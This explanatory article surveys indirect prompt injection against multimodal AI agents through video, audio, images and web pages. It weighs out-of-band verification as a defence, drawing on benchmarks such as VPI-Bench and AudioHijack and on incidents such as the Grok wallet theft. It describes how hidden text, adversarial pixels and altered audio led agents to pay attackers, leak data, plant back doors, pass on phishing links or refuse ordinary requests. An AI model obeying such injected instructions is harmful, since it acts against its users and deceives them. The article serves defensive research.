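# Out-of-band verification for AI agents that act on instructions hidden in video, audio, images and web pages

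## How agents come to obey instructions in what they watch, hear and read

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as sending email, clicking or paying. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses much the same working definition. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Many of these models are now multimodal, meaning they take in images, sound or video as well as words. An agent can therefore watch a video for its user, and it can also end up following instructions that the video's maker has placed in it.

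Indirect prompt injection (injection for short) means placing instructions in material an agent will read, see or hear, so that it obeys someone other than its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) first described it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or opens email on its own, anyone who can write a page or an email can attack it. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. One of their targets was Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant running on GPT-4, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Instructions hidden from the user on that page changed what the assistant did. Greshake and colleagues also built an example with the instructions in an image, and expected new ways to attack as models learned to take in other media.

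One proposed safeguard comes from fraud prevention, where a bank may call a customer back on a known number before releasing a large payment. An agent about to pay, delete or disclose something would likewise wait for a person to confirm the action over a separate, trusted channel. The protection this could provide depends on how injection works and what the attacker can reach.

### One task, step by step

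When a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's three-minute product video and email the summary to a colleague, the software around the model first combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the video into one input. Google's documentation for its Gemini models shows the request and the video as adjacent items in one list. By default, the service samples one frame per second of video and converts the frames and sound into tokens, the small units a model processes. At the lower resolution setting, each second of video becomes about 100 tokens, so the supplier's video adds about 18,000 tokens to the input, compared with perhaps thirty from the user's request.

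*Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, reads text, sound and video as a single sequence. The system divides the video into short stretches of equal length and places the picture tokens of each stretch before its sound tokens. A caption on a slide, the narrator's voice and the user's request all become tokens in the same sequence. Some recent Gemini models can instead load only the frames, sound or transcript that seem relevant to the question. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos, but whatever the model loads still comes from whoever supplied the video.

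The model then makes a tool call, a structured request for other software to act. Here the call gives the mail program an address, a subject line and a text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model emits the call, the surrounding software executes it, and the result goes into the model's next input. Each turn of the loop can bring in more outside material.

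If the video also contains an instruction to forward the user's invoices to an outside address, and the model follows it, the model makes a second mail call as well formed as the first. The mail program receives this call under the user's own login, and nothing in the call shows whether the user or the video prompted it.

### Why the model has no firm boundary

Databases had a similar weakness. If a website builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor who types fragments of a command can get them executed. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the queries. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries. They fix the structure of the query first and leave empty slots for the visitor's text, which the database engine can then only treat as a value.

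David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals not to expect that the same can be done for a model. A database engine handles instructions and data by different routes, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so it has no separate slot for the visitor's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no equivalent, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The user's task can also require the model to use the untrusted text. A summary of a supplier's video has to depend on its contents, including any request the supplier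 makes, such as asking customers to use a new billing address. Only the meaning of the task distinguishes reporting that request, which is the job, from acting on it, which may be fraud.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a privileged program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of a party that lacks them. The classic kind can be fixed, but he argues that the language model can't, and that designers should limit what a confused model can do.

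Developers use special markers to label where the user's turn and outside material begin, and they train the model to rank the user higher. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity reflects these labels. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that the probes could learn only the label's effect. Then they ran the probes on text whose style didn't match its label. In one model, text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output scored 87.6% as user text and 9.3% as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% of the time where they measured the most. The second finding is a correlation, but it would be surprising if the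 labels reliably determined which text the model treats as the user's.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the problem a mathematical form. Take some internal representation of a piece of text and ask the best possible judge whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely beforehand, the judge errs with probability

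½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. The word "send" enters the model as the same vector whoever wrote it. At that stage, then, the distributions overlap, TV is below 1 and some error remains. For later stages, where the model has mixed each word with its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention under that assumption, but it says little about how often a given model will fail: a TV of 0.98 would leave an error of 1%. Nor does it cover systems in which something outside the model authorises the tool calls.

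*LLMON* (2026) proposes a markup language that keeps instructions and data in separate labelled blocks, with models trained to execute only the instructions that an explicit call names. On a test with competing instructions, accuracy rose from almost zero to above 83%. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) extends the approach with training examples that contain up to three competing instructions. This is a real gain in reliability, but it is weaker evidence of security because nobody wrote the competing instructions to find cases where the model still fails. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

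### Three ways an instruction can sit in media

An instruction may be plainly visible or audible, as when a narrator speaks it or it appears in ordinary type on a slide or web page. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for Brave, the maker of a competing browser, reported such a case in October 2025 in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. When a user merely asked the AI browser Fellou to visit a page, the browser passed the page's visible text to its model along with the request, and the model obeyed instructions in that text. Users may miss even visible instructions, because people delegate reading and watching to avoid doing it themselves.

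Other instructions are readable by the machine but easy for people to miss, such as tiny or very faint text. A suspicious person could find them by magnifying the text or raising the contrast. Chaikin and Sahib found this weakness in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet lets users ask questions about a screenshot, and its model treated barely visible text in the image as a command. The invisible page text that steered Bing Chat is another example.

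Finally, an attacker can hide an instruction in slight changes throughout a picture or recording, which the model detects but people do not notice. The technique comes from research on adversarial examples, in which tiny changes made image classifiers mislabel pictures. Looking harder does not help, because there may be no words to find. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) reports that instructions carried in audio steered multimodal agents into harmful actions without the user perceiving the instructions.

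A person checking the video would thus catch some injections, such as an instruction spoken by the narrator, and miss others, such as an invisible change to the pixels. Both can lead the agent to make the same payment to the wrong account, which is a large part of the appeal of checking actions instead of media.

### In-band and out-of-band

The term "in-band signalling" comes from telephony. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, describes it as the mixing of control signals into a network's payload, and gives the old US telephone network as perhaps the most famous case. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the tones that controlled telephone switches in the 1960s travelled along the same path as callers' voices. Anyone who could produce a 2,600-hertz tone, even with a toy whistle from a cereal box, could make free calls. AT&T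 could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not prevent this class of attack while voice and control signals shared a path. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the switches with tones.

Control is in-band when it travels with the content and out-of-band when it travels separately. Injection is an in-band attack. Schneier on Security draws the parallel but says it is limited, because nobody knows how to separate a language model's commands from its data. The model is useful because its behaviour changes in response to input. Any separation has to come after the model, between its decision and the outside world. Two different arrangements of this kind are now called "out-of-band".

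Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a different channel from the one it arrived on, as when a bank calls a customer back. For AI agents, it applies to consequential actions, which are hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or the release of private data. The separate channel, called the confirming channel, shows the action to an approver and returns the answer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey that found some form of approval in 15 of 21 production agent systems. But approval is often in-band, meaning that the question appears in the agent's own chat window, where the agent writes it and anyone able to post can answer it. Approval on the user's phone can be out-of-band, provided the agent can neither write the question nor answer it.

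Narisetty and colleagues use "out-of-band defense" in a different sense, to mean enforcement outside the model. Fixed rules in ordinary software allow or block an agent's actions regardless of the model's output. For example, a rule might block an agent from sending mail to new addresses once it has processed outside material. The rule applies the same way every time without human input, which avoids errors from fatigue or a misread screen. But it can't take into account whether the user wanted a particular message to go to a new address. A person can judge that, if the confirming channel shows the action accurately and the person reads it. Designers can combine the two by using fixed rules to select the calls that need a person's approval.

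### The attacker, and how researchers count success

The attacker considered here creates or alters the supplier's video, its soundtrack or the page around it, but does not control the user's request, the model or the confirming channel. This is close to the threat model of Narisetty and colleagues, whose attacker controls at least one source of untrusted content and knows the system's design, but cannot tamper with the model's weights or the enforcement layer. Kodathala and colleagues go further and treat the agent as hostile, free to choose every tool call and every word it shows the user. This assumption is the more useful starting point for judging a confirming channel, because the channel matters most once an injection has worked. Their threat model excludes theft or compromise of the user's phone, and users who knowingly approve something harmful.

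Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Which of the two is counted makes a large difference. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent on AgentDojo, a suite of simulated workplaces in which an agent working on a legitimate task meets material meant to divert it to a hostile one. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the average success rate over five hostile tasks was 57% when the testers tried each attack once and 80% when they tried each 25 times. The agent ran on a model from October 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but attackers who can retry easily still benefit from doing so. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives a coarser measure. In more than 250,000 attempts, contestants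 found at least one successful attack against each of 13 frontier models.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting, a defence that marks off parts of the input with delimiters, let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but over 95% of the adapted ones. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure.

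Enforcement outside the model has been tested much less against adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Progent cut the mean attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get past it did no better, at 2.6%. They tested one small model with one attack template, and describe the result as a single data point. An adaptive attacker facing out-of-band verification could also target the approver, by manipulating what the approval request appears to say or how many requests arrive.

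## Attacks through images, screens and web pages

An attacker's options depend on whether an agent reads a web page as text, as a picture, or as both. An agent that reads the text works through the HTML, the code that describes the page, and can pick up words that the browser never displays. *SnapGuard* (2026) defines screenshot-based agents as working solely from the rendered page, without the HTML. These agents can read words inside an image, but they can't see hidden page text or the address behind each button.

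### VPI-Bench and the agents of 2025

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on imitations of five services: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email client and Messenger. In each case a user gave the agent a harmless task, such as buying glasses at the lowest price, and then stopped watching. The attacker controlled either a pop-up (on the shopping, travel and news sites) or a message (in the email client and Messenger), which openly told the agent to do something else. A user who was watching would usually have noticed it. In 54.9% of the cases the attacker wanted both an unauthorised action, such as changing a file, and the release of private data, and in the rest only one of these.

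Two of the eight agents were "computer-use" agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. They worked from screenshots and controlled a whole computer, including its files and command line. The other six were "browser-use" agents, which could act only inside a browser and had access to a page's HTML as well as its appearance.

Cao and colleagues counted a case as attempted if the agent started the attacker's task and as successful only if the agent finished it. Three language models classified each record by majority vote, which matched human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completion. The attack success rate in the table is the share of test cases in which the agent finished the attacker's task, averaged over three runs.

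| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use, Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Computer-use, Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Browser-use, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser-use, GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Browser-use, Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
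| Browser-use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Browser-use, Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Browser-use, DeepSeek V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

Some of the lower figures reflect agents failing to finish the attacker's task more than declining to do it. Llama 4 Maverick started the attacker's task in every Amazon case but finished it in only 73.7%. On the three sites with pop-ups, every browser-use agent attempted at least 94.7% of the attacks.

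Sonnet 3.7 was tested in both groups. On Amazon, attacks against it succeeded 31.7% of the time when it ran as a computer-use agent and 100% of the time when it ran as a browser-use agent. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the protections Anthropic built into its computer-use system. They may be right, but the two groups also had different tools and test cases, so the comparison can't isolate the protections' effect. Adding a warning to the agents' standing instructions made no consistent difference.

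The results also depended on how well the attacker's request fitted the user's. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.67% of the attacks when the user asked it to reply to emails, but 16.67% when the user asked only for a summary. Sonnet 3.5, which resisted nearly all the pop-ups, completed about half the attacks on Messenger, where sending and acting on messages is ordinary work. A person approving the agent's actions would also find injections that resemble the task the hardest to spot.

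These agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the table shows how older agents performed. Some of its cells are also based on few cases, since only 7.5% of the 306 came from Messenger.

### Later tests of agents that work from screenshots

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents on phone screens from ten widely used apps. The attacker controlled only content that ordinary users can post, and all five agents were vulnerable. How realistic the planted content looked did not predict whether it worked, which counts against relying on filters that look for crude fakes. The test covered only one screenshot and one step, so it cannot show whether an agent would have corrected itself later or what harm would have followed.

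The pop-ups in VPI-Bench openly stated what the attacker wanted the agent to do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead used pop-ups that looked like everyday notices, with the harmful destination only in the HTML. The attacker controlled the pop-up and whatever its button led to. The benchmark had 360 such pages on copies of ten real websites, half for an agent that received only screenshots and half for an agent that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack succeeded if, before any defence intervened, the agent requested the attacker's file, typed into the attacker's sign-in form or granted the attacker a permission. With no defence, attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs for the screenshot-only agent and 89.3% for the other.

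This attack is close to ordinary phishing. The pop-up doesn't tell the agent to abandon the user's task, and signing in again looks like a step towards finishing it. Several defences that had cut the success rate of VPI-Bench's pop-ups to nearly 0% did little against this attack, and three detectors never flagged these pages. SnapGuard, a detector that reads screenshots, did better against fixed attacks, which succeeded in 24.3% of runs for the screenshot-only agent and 15.9% for the other. Zhang and colleagues then let an adaptive attacker revise each page over up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. Success rates against SnapGuard rose to 78.3% and 80.6%, and the average across all the defences was about 92% for both agents.

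One of the defences, DeAction, resembles action confirmation because it compares each proposed action with the user's task before allowing it. The adaptive attacker still succeeded in 88.3% of runs against the screenshot-only agent and 74.1% against the other agent. DeAction relies on the screenshot, which does not show the address behind the button, so a person approving the same click from that screenshot would not see the address either.

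Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their own attack pages, which cut the success rate of the fixed attacks to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the other agent, up from 1.1% for both, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Without further changes, the adapted pages also worked on two other open models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. The tests included no large commercial model, so they are better evidence about the defences than about the agents most people use.

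### InkJect: instructions in an apparently blank image

In July 2026 the trade press reported on an attack that DeepKeep, an AI security company, calls InkJect. According to *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026), the attacker hides instructions in an image and places it in a public code repository. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. The model processed the image and followed the hidden instructions. It added the page but also a member login with administrator credentials that would have given the attacker full access. Nothing alerted the developer to the login.

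DeepKeep tested two variants on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, one with text that people could barely see and one with text that scanning software failed to read. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, a Russian-language account, that all four models obeyed in both variants, although they would have refused the same commands in plain text. DeepKeep informed OpenAI and Anthropic.

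The disclosure shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it works. Davison writes that success rates varied between models, but neither he nor Antipov gives a rate or a number of attempts, or names a victim outside DeepKeep's tests. The attack also requires the agent to fetch an image from somewhere the attacker can put one. The agent completed the requested job, which is troubling for a safeguard based on approvals. A developer asked to approve "publish the new page" would probably have said yes, and the page would have been published with the back door in it.

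### The same content as text and as a picture

In a controlled comparison, *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mostly found that models were less likely to follow injected commands in images than in text, although InkJect might suggest the opposite. The researchers gave six models the same 191 documents, once as text and once as page images, with a question to answer and an injected command in each. The commands were harmless instructions to add a marker to the answer, put it in a set format, or replace it with a fixed phrase.

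For the first two commands, every model obeyed less often when the document was an image. GPT-5-nano added the marker in 78% of its answers from text and in none from images, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 94% to 47%. Haiku 5.5 rarely obeyed in either form. The results differed for the third command, which still made Qwen3-VL-8B replace its answer in 78% of cases with images, compared with 99% with text.

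Failure to read the text in images doesn't fully explain the difference. Models could often transcribe an injected command that they had not carried out, and they carried it out more often from the same page when the user had authorised it. The protection was also fragile. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker try up to eight versions of a command, the gap for adding and formatting largely closed for Qwen and Gemini, though not for GPT-5-nano. Converting documents to images can also reduce accuracy. Qwen kept only 62% of its score on questions that required combining two passages.

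These findings need not contradict DeepKeep's. DeepKeep used commands that it expected the models to refuse as text, so putting them in a picture could only help the attacker. Liu and colleagues used harmless commands that most of the models readily obeyed as text, and their models answered questions without using tools. Putting a command in a picture may make a model less likely to follow it and a safeguard less likely to notice it.

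*BrowseSafe++* (2026) provides separate evidence for the second effect. It compared how well models detect injections in page text and in full-page screenshots, using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct and is 100 for a perfect detector. GPT-5.4 nano dropped from 78.43 on text to 37.53 on screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dropped only from 83.23 to 78.70. A purpose-built detector scored 93.32 on screenshots, with false alarms on about 6% of harmless pages. A general model's good result on text is therefore a poor guide to how well it will guard an agent that works from screenshots.

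People don't see all the text on a web page. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed about 15,400 injections on public web pages and servers, about 70% of them in parts of the HTML that browsers never display. An agent that works only from screenshots would never see those. Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages containing injections, in 5,200 trials across four page formats. With plain text, compliance with the injections reached 8% among the smaller models. With formats that preserved the page's structure, it fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Reducing a page to plain text, a common and easy step, seems to remove clues that help a model recognise injected text.

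Adrian Saxton, who runs a system of several AI agents at home, tested this step by publishing a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions planted in it for AI readers (*Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton, 2026). They asked the assistant to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and tell him that a £52 subscription was free. Text extraction dropped two before they reached a model, because it discarded the parts of the HTML where he had put them. The other four arrived as ordinary page text, because the extraction software ignores the styling that hides words from people.

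Saxton then asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could write files, run commands and send email. All three answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and obeyed none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks or agents, and no sent email.

That is a good result, though it comes from one page and one person's system. Saxton doesn't rely on it, because he expects the next page to use different words. He relies on a separate program outside the model. Once an agent has read a page, the program blocks, for the rest of the run, any tool call that would write, send or execute something. The program had nothing to block in this test, so the test shows only how the models behaved.

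The hidden material was much less suspicious in James Howard's experiment for *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026). He prepared two algebra quizzes that looked identical, each with five numbered problems and an optional challenge. A PDF file can carry a layer of machine-readable text that differs from the visible page. In one quiz, this layer contained a sixth problem and requests addressed to an AI, including one to state which model it was. Howard gave each quiz to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet.

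Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly, and both noted that it was not on the printed page. Neither visibly complied with the requests addressed to an AI. With the unaltered quiz, neither added a problem. Each assistant was run only once with each quiz, so the experiment gives no failure rate, and the extra equation was harmless. But the result shows that an outsider can add to an agent's task without writing anything that looks like an attack. The assistants recognised the hidden commands and set them aside, but treated the extra problem as part of the quiz. Howard caught it because he knew there should have been five problems.

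### Cases outside the laboratory

Most injections on the open web are nuisances rather than crimes. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of a large public crawl from October 2025, and found injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight in a million. Site operators had placed about 80% of them. Some were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content or to expose automated visitors, and others to improve somebody's reputation. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed injections that used unusual wording or were inside images.

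Some websites have attempted theft through AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler around the start of July 2026, describes a site posing as documentation for programming software. Hidden text told visiting agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the site also offered payment in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, using no real money. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to get agents to vouch for it. Two of the 26 models did so under some conditions, but none did when they also had the real site to compare.

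The attacker's intent is plain, but Zscaler did not show that any agent in real use had lost money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested and may have come from earlier schemes. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent made it. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker of Zscaler suggests that the attacker kept the sums small to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid suspicion. He recommends human approval for every financial transaction. If he is right about the sums, a rule that requires approval only above some amount would miss this attack.

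Some attackers use an AI assistant to deceive the person it works for. In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign that combined a conventional lure for the recipient with hidden instructions for an AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that if the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant's summary of the inbox could present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority item about changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no losses, so this too is evidence of intent. In these cases the agent doesn't have to send or pay anything itself, only misinform an employee who then makes the payment. A check on the agent's own actions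 would not catch that, and a request to approve the payment could reach someone the assistant had already misled.

In May 2026, an attacker got cryptocurrency transferred out of a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted to the social network X, had automatically created the wallet for Grok's account. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker first used a membership token to expand what the wallet could do, then posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok decoded it in a public reply that asked Bankr's bot to send tokens. The bot treated the reply as a command and transferred 3 billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000 at the time. The transfer is on the public ledger, but the attacker's post has disappeared, so the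 account of its contents rests on what others wrote about it. This is why the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* marks most steps as "reportedly".

This case involved an actual loss, though Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, a group of DRB holders replied that the attacker did not offer to return the funds until the community had obtained his personal details. The fate of the remaining 20% was still under discussion.

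Grok wrote a sentence that Bankr's bot had permission to act on, and the attack didn't depend on an image or hidden page text. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the rule was missing after a rewrite. Bankr has since added a stricter one. CryptoSlate lists recipient limits, spending limits and human confirmation among the controls that would have changed the outcome. Human confirmation would have required a person to ask, though, and BeInCrypto reports that the wallet had no administrator at xAI. It was controlled entirely through Grok's X account, which had just issued the instruction.

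## Attacks through sound and video

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (July 2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues showed that a sound clip could carry an instruction to a chatbot. They gave altered images and sounds to two open models: LLaVA, which takes in images, and PandaGPT, which takes in images and sound. In some examples, the user asked about the clip and the model replied with text the attacker had chosen, such as a phishing message. In others, the model's first reply contained the attacker's instruction. Because a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, the model kept following that instruction in later answers, while still describing the picture or sound correctly. The chatbot did not need web access, because a user might upload a clip received by email.

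These were proofs of concept. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave no success rates, had full access to both models' internals and did not try to hide the changes. They had first tried adding a spoken instruction to a recording or writing one on an image, but this did not work on either model.

The simple approach that failed in 2023 probably failed on PandaGPT because the model recognizes speech poorly. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added a voice stating a false answer to the soundtracks of videos, then asked several models questions about the videos. PandaGPT's answers hardly changed, which Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute to its weak speech recognition. Newer models repeated the false answer far more often, so the approach has become realistic.

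### What an outsider controls

In early voice assistants built on language models, one program transcribed the user's speech, a language model answered the transcript, and a third program read the answer aloud. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this arrangement is slow and loses information such as tone of voice. Recent models take in the sound directly. Some turn it into tokens from a fixed audio vocabulary, and others into the same kind of numerical vectors that represent words.

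In older systems that transcribe audio before passing it to a model, an injected instruction has to appear in the transcript as words, where a filter or a person could find it. A model that takes in sound directly doesn't have to produce a transcript. The older systems are not safe either, since researchers had already found ways to alter recordings so that transcription programs produced the wrong words.

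Most published attacks on these models are jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. A jailbreaker controls the whole request and has little reason to hide anything. An outsider, like the supplier with the product video, controls only the recording. The altered recording has to work with user requests that the outsider cannot see in advance and that compete with it for the model's attention. It also has to sound ordinary, because the user may be listening.

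Outsiders can get a recording to a model in many ways. Chen and colleagues list online videos and music that users ask about, meetings where an assistant listens to every participant, and agents that fetch media on their own from messages and web pages.

### AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues built an attack called AudioHijack to test whether an outsider could work within these limits. They tried it on 13 open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They aimed to cause six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to be unable to hear the audio, refusing an ordinary request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, taking on a different identity, and misusing a tool. They paired each altered clip with 100 user requests that they had not used to prepare it.

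The attack success rate, meaning the share of those trials in which the model misbehaved as intended, averaged between 79% and 96% depending on the misbehaviour. Three language models judged the 13,000 trials covering the five kinds of misbehaviour that involved no tools, for which the averages ranged from 84% to 94%. One model, SpeechGPT, misbehaved in only 15% to 42% of trials. It has an audio vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, against more than 16,300 in two similar models, and Chen and colleagues think this limited the attack.

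Only three of the models could use tools. The researchers gave them tools to search the web, download a file, list calendar entries and send email. In the hardest attack, the model had to read the user's calendar and then email the entries to the attacker. This succeeded in 95% of trials on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. The attack failed more often on Voxtral-Mini largely because that model often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. This suggests that confirming actions can help, although the hijacked model itself decided whether to ask, and it asked in the same conversation.

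Chen and colleagues base their claim that users would not notice the changes on acoustic measurements and asked no listeners. They report a signal-to-noise ratio above 28.6 decibels, meaning that the sound carried more than 700 times the power of the alteration. Altered speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, a standard estimate of perceived speech quality that runs to about 4.5. But the altered clips have a slight echo, as if recorded in a room, and the researchers compared them with the original plus a natural echo, so the echo itself did not count as distortion. It would probably not make an ordinary user suspicious, but nobody tested that.

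When Chen and colleagues altered only a short stretch of a recording, their attack succeeded less often on longer recordings. On one small model, the success rate fell from 97% for a one-minute recording to 58% for a ten-minute one. Altering a longer stretch reversed most of the drop, so length alone gives little protection.

#### Tests on commercial voice agents

AudioHijack needs access to the target model's internals, which an outsider has only if the developer publishes the model. Many developers publish the model they sell or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues used open models to prepare audio clips, then sent the clips to three commercial voice agents, one on Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. The table gives the share of trials in which each agent misbehaved as the researchers intended.

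| Misbehaviour | Azure, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it cannot hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers had a published version of the same model for the first two agents. For Voxtral Small, they had only a smaller related model that processes sound in the same way but uses a different language model. The lower figures in the last column suggest how quickly the attack weakens as the target becomes less similar to the model used to prepare it.

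These rates overstate how often a new attack would succeed, because Chen and colleagues sent only clips that had already worked on their own machines, 50 for each misbehaviour. They also supplied the tools, so the agents were not running inside a finished product with a real mailbox. They tested no model whose developer keeps all related models private, and they say attacks still transfer poorly between model families. They reported the weakness to both companies.

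#### Defences against AudioHijack

Adding a warning with worked examples to the model's instructions barely helped, lowering the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for four of the six misbehaviours. Asking the model to compare its own answer with the user's request caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings. This check missed nearly all cases where the model refused or said it could not hear, because such answers look harmless.

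Another approach hid parts of the audio from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. When tuned so that both error rates were equal, it missed 21% to 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless clips. Filtering or compressing the sound first, a technique from an older defence for speech recognition, did little better than chance.

The best results came from inspecting the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the answer. AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention away from the user's request. A detector trained to spot this shift caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks to evade the detector, it still caught 69% of them, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten points. The detector needs access to the model's internals,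 so a company that buys its model as a service could not install it.

### Sound from someone nearby

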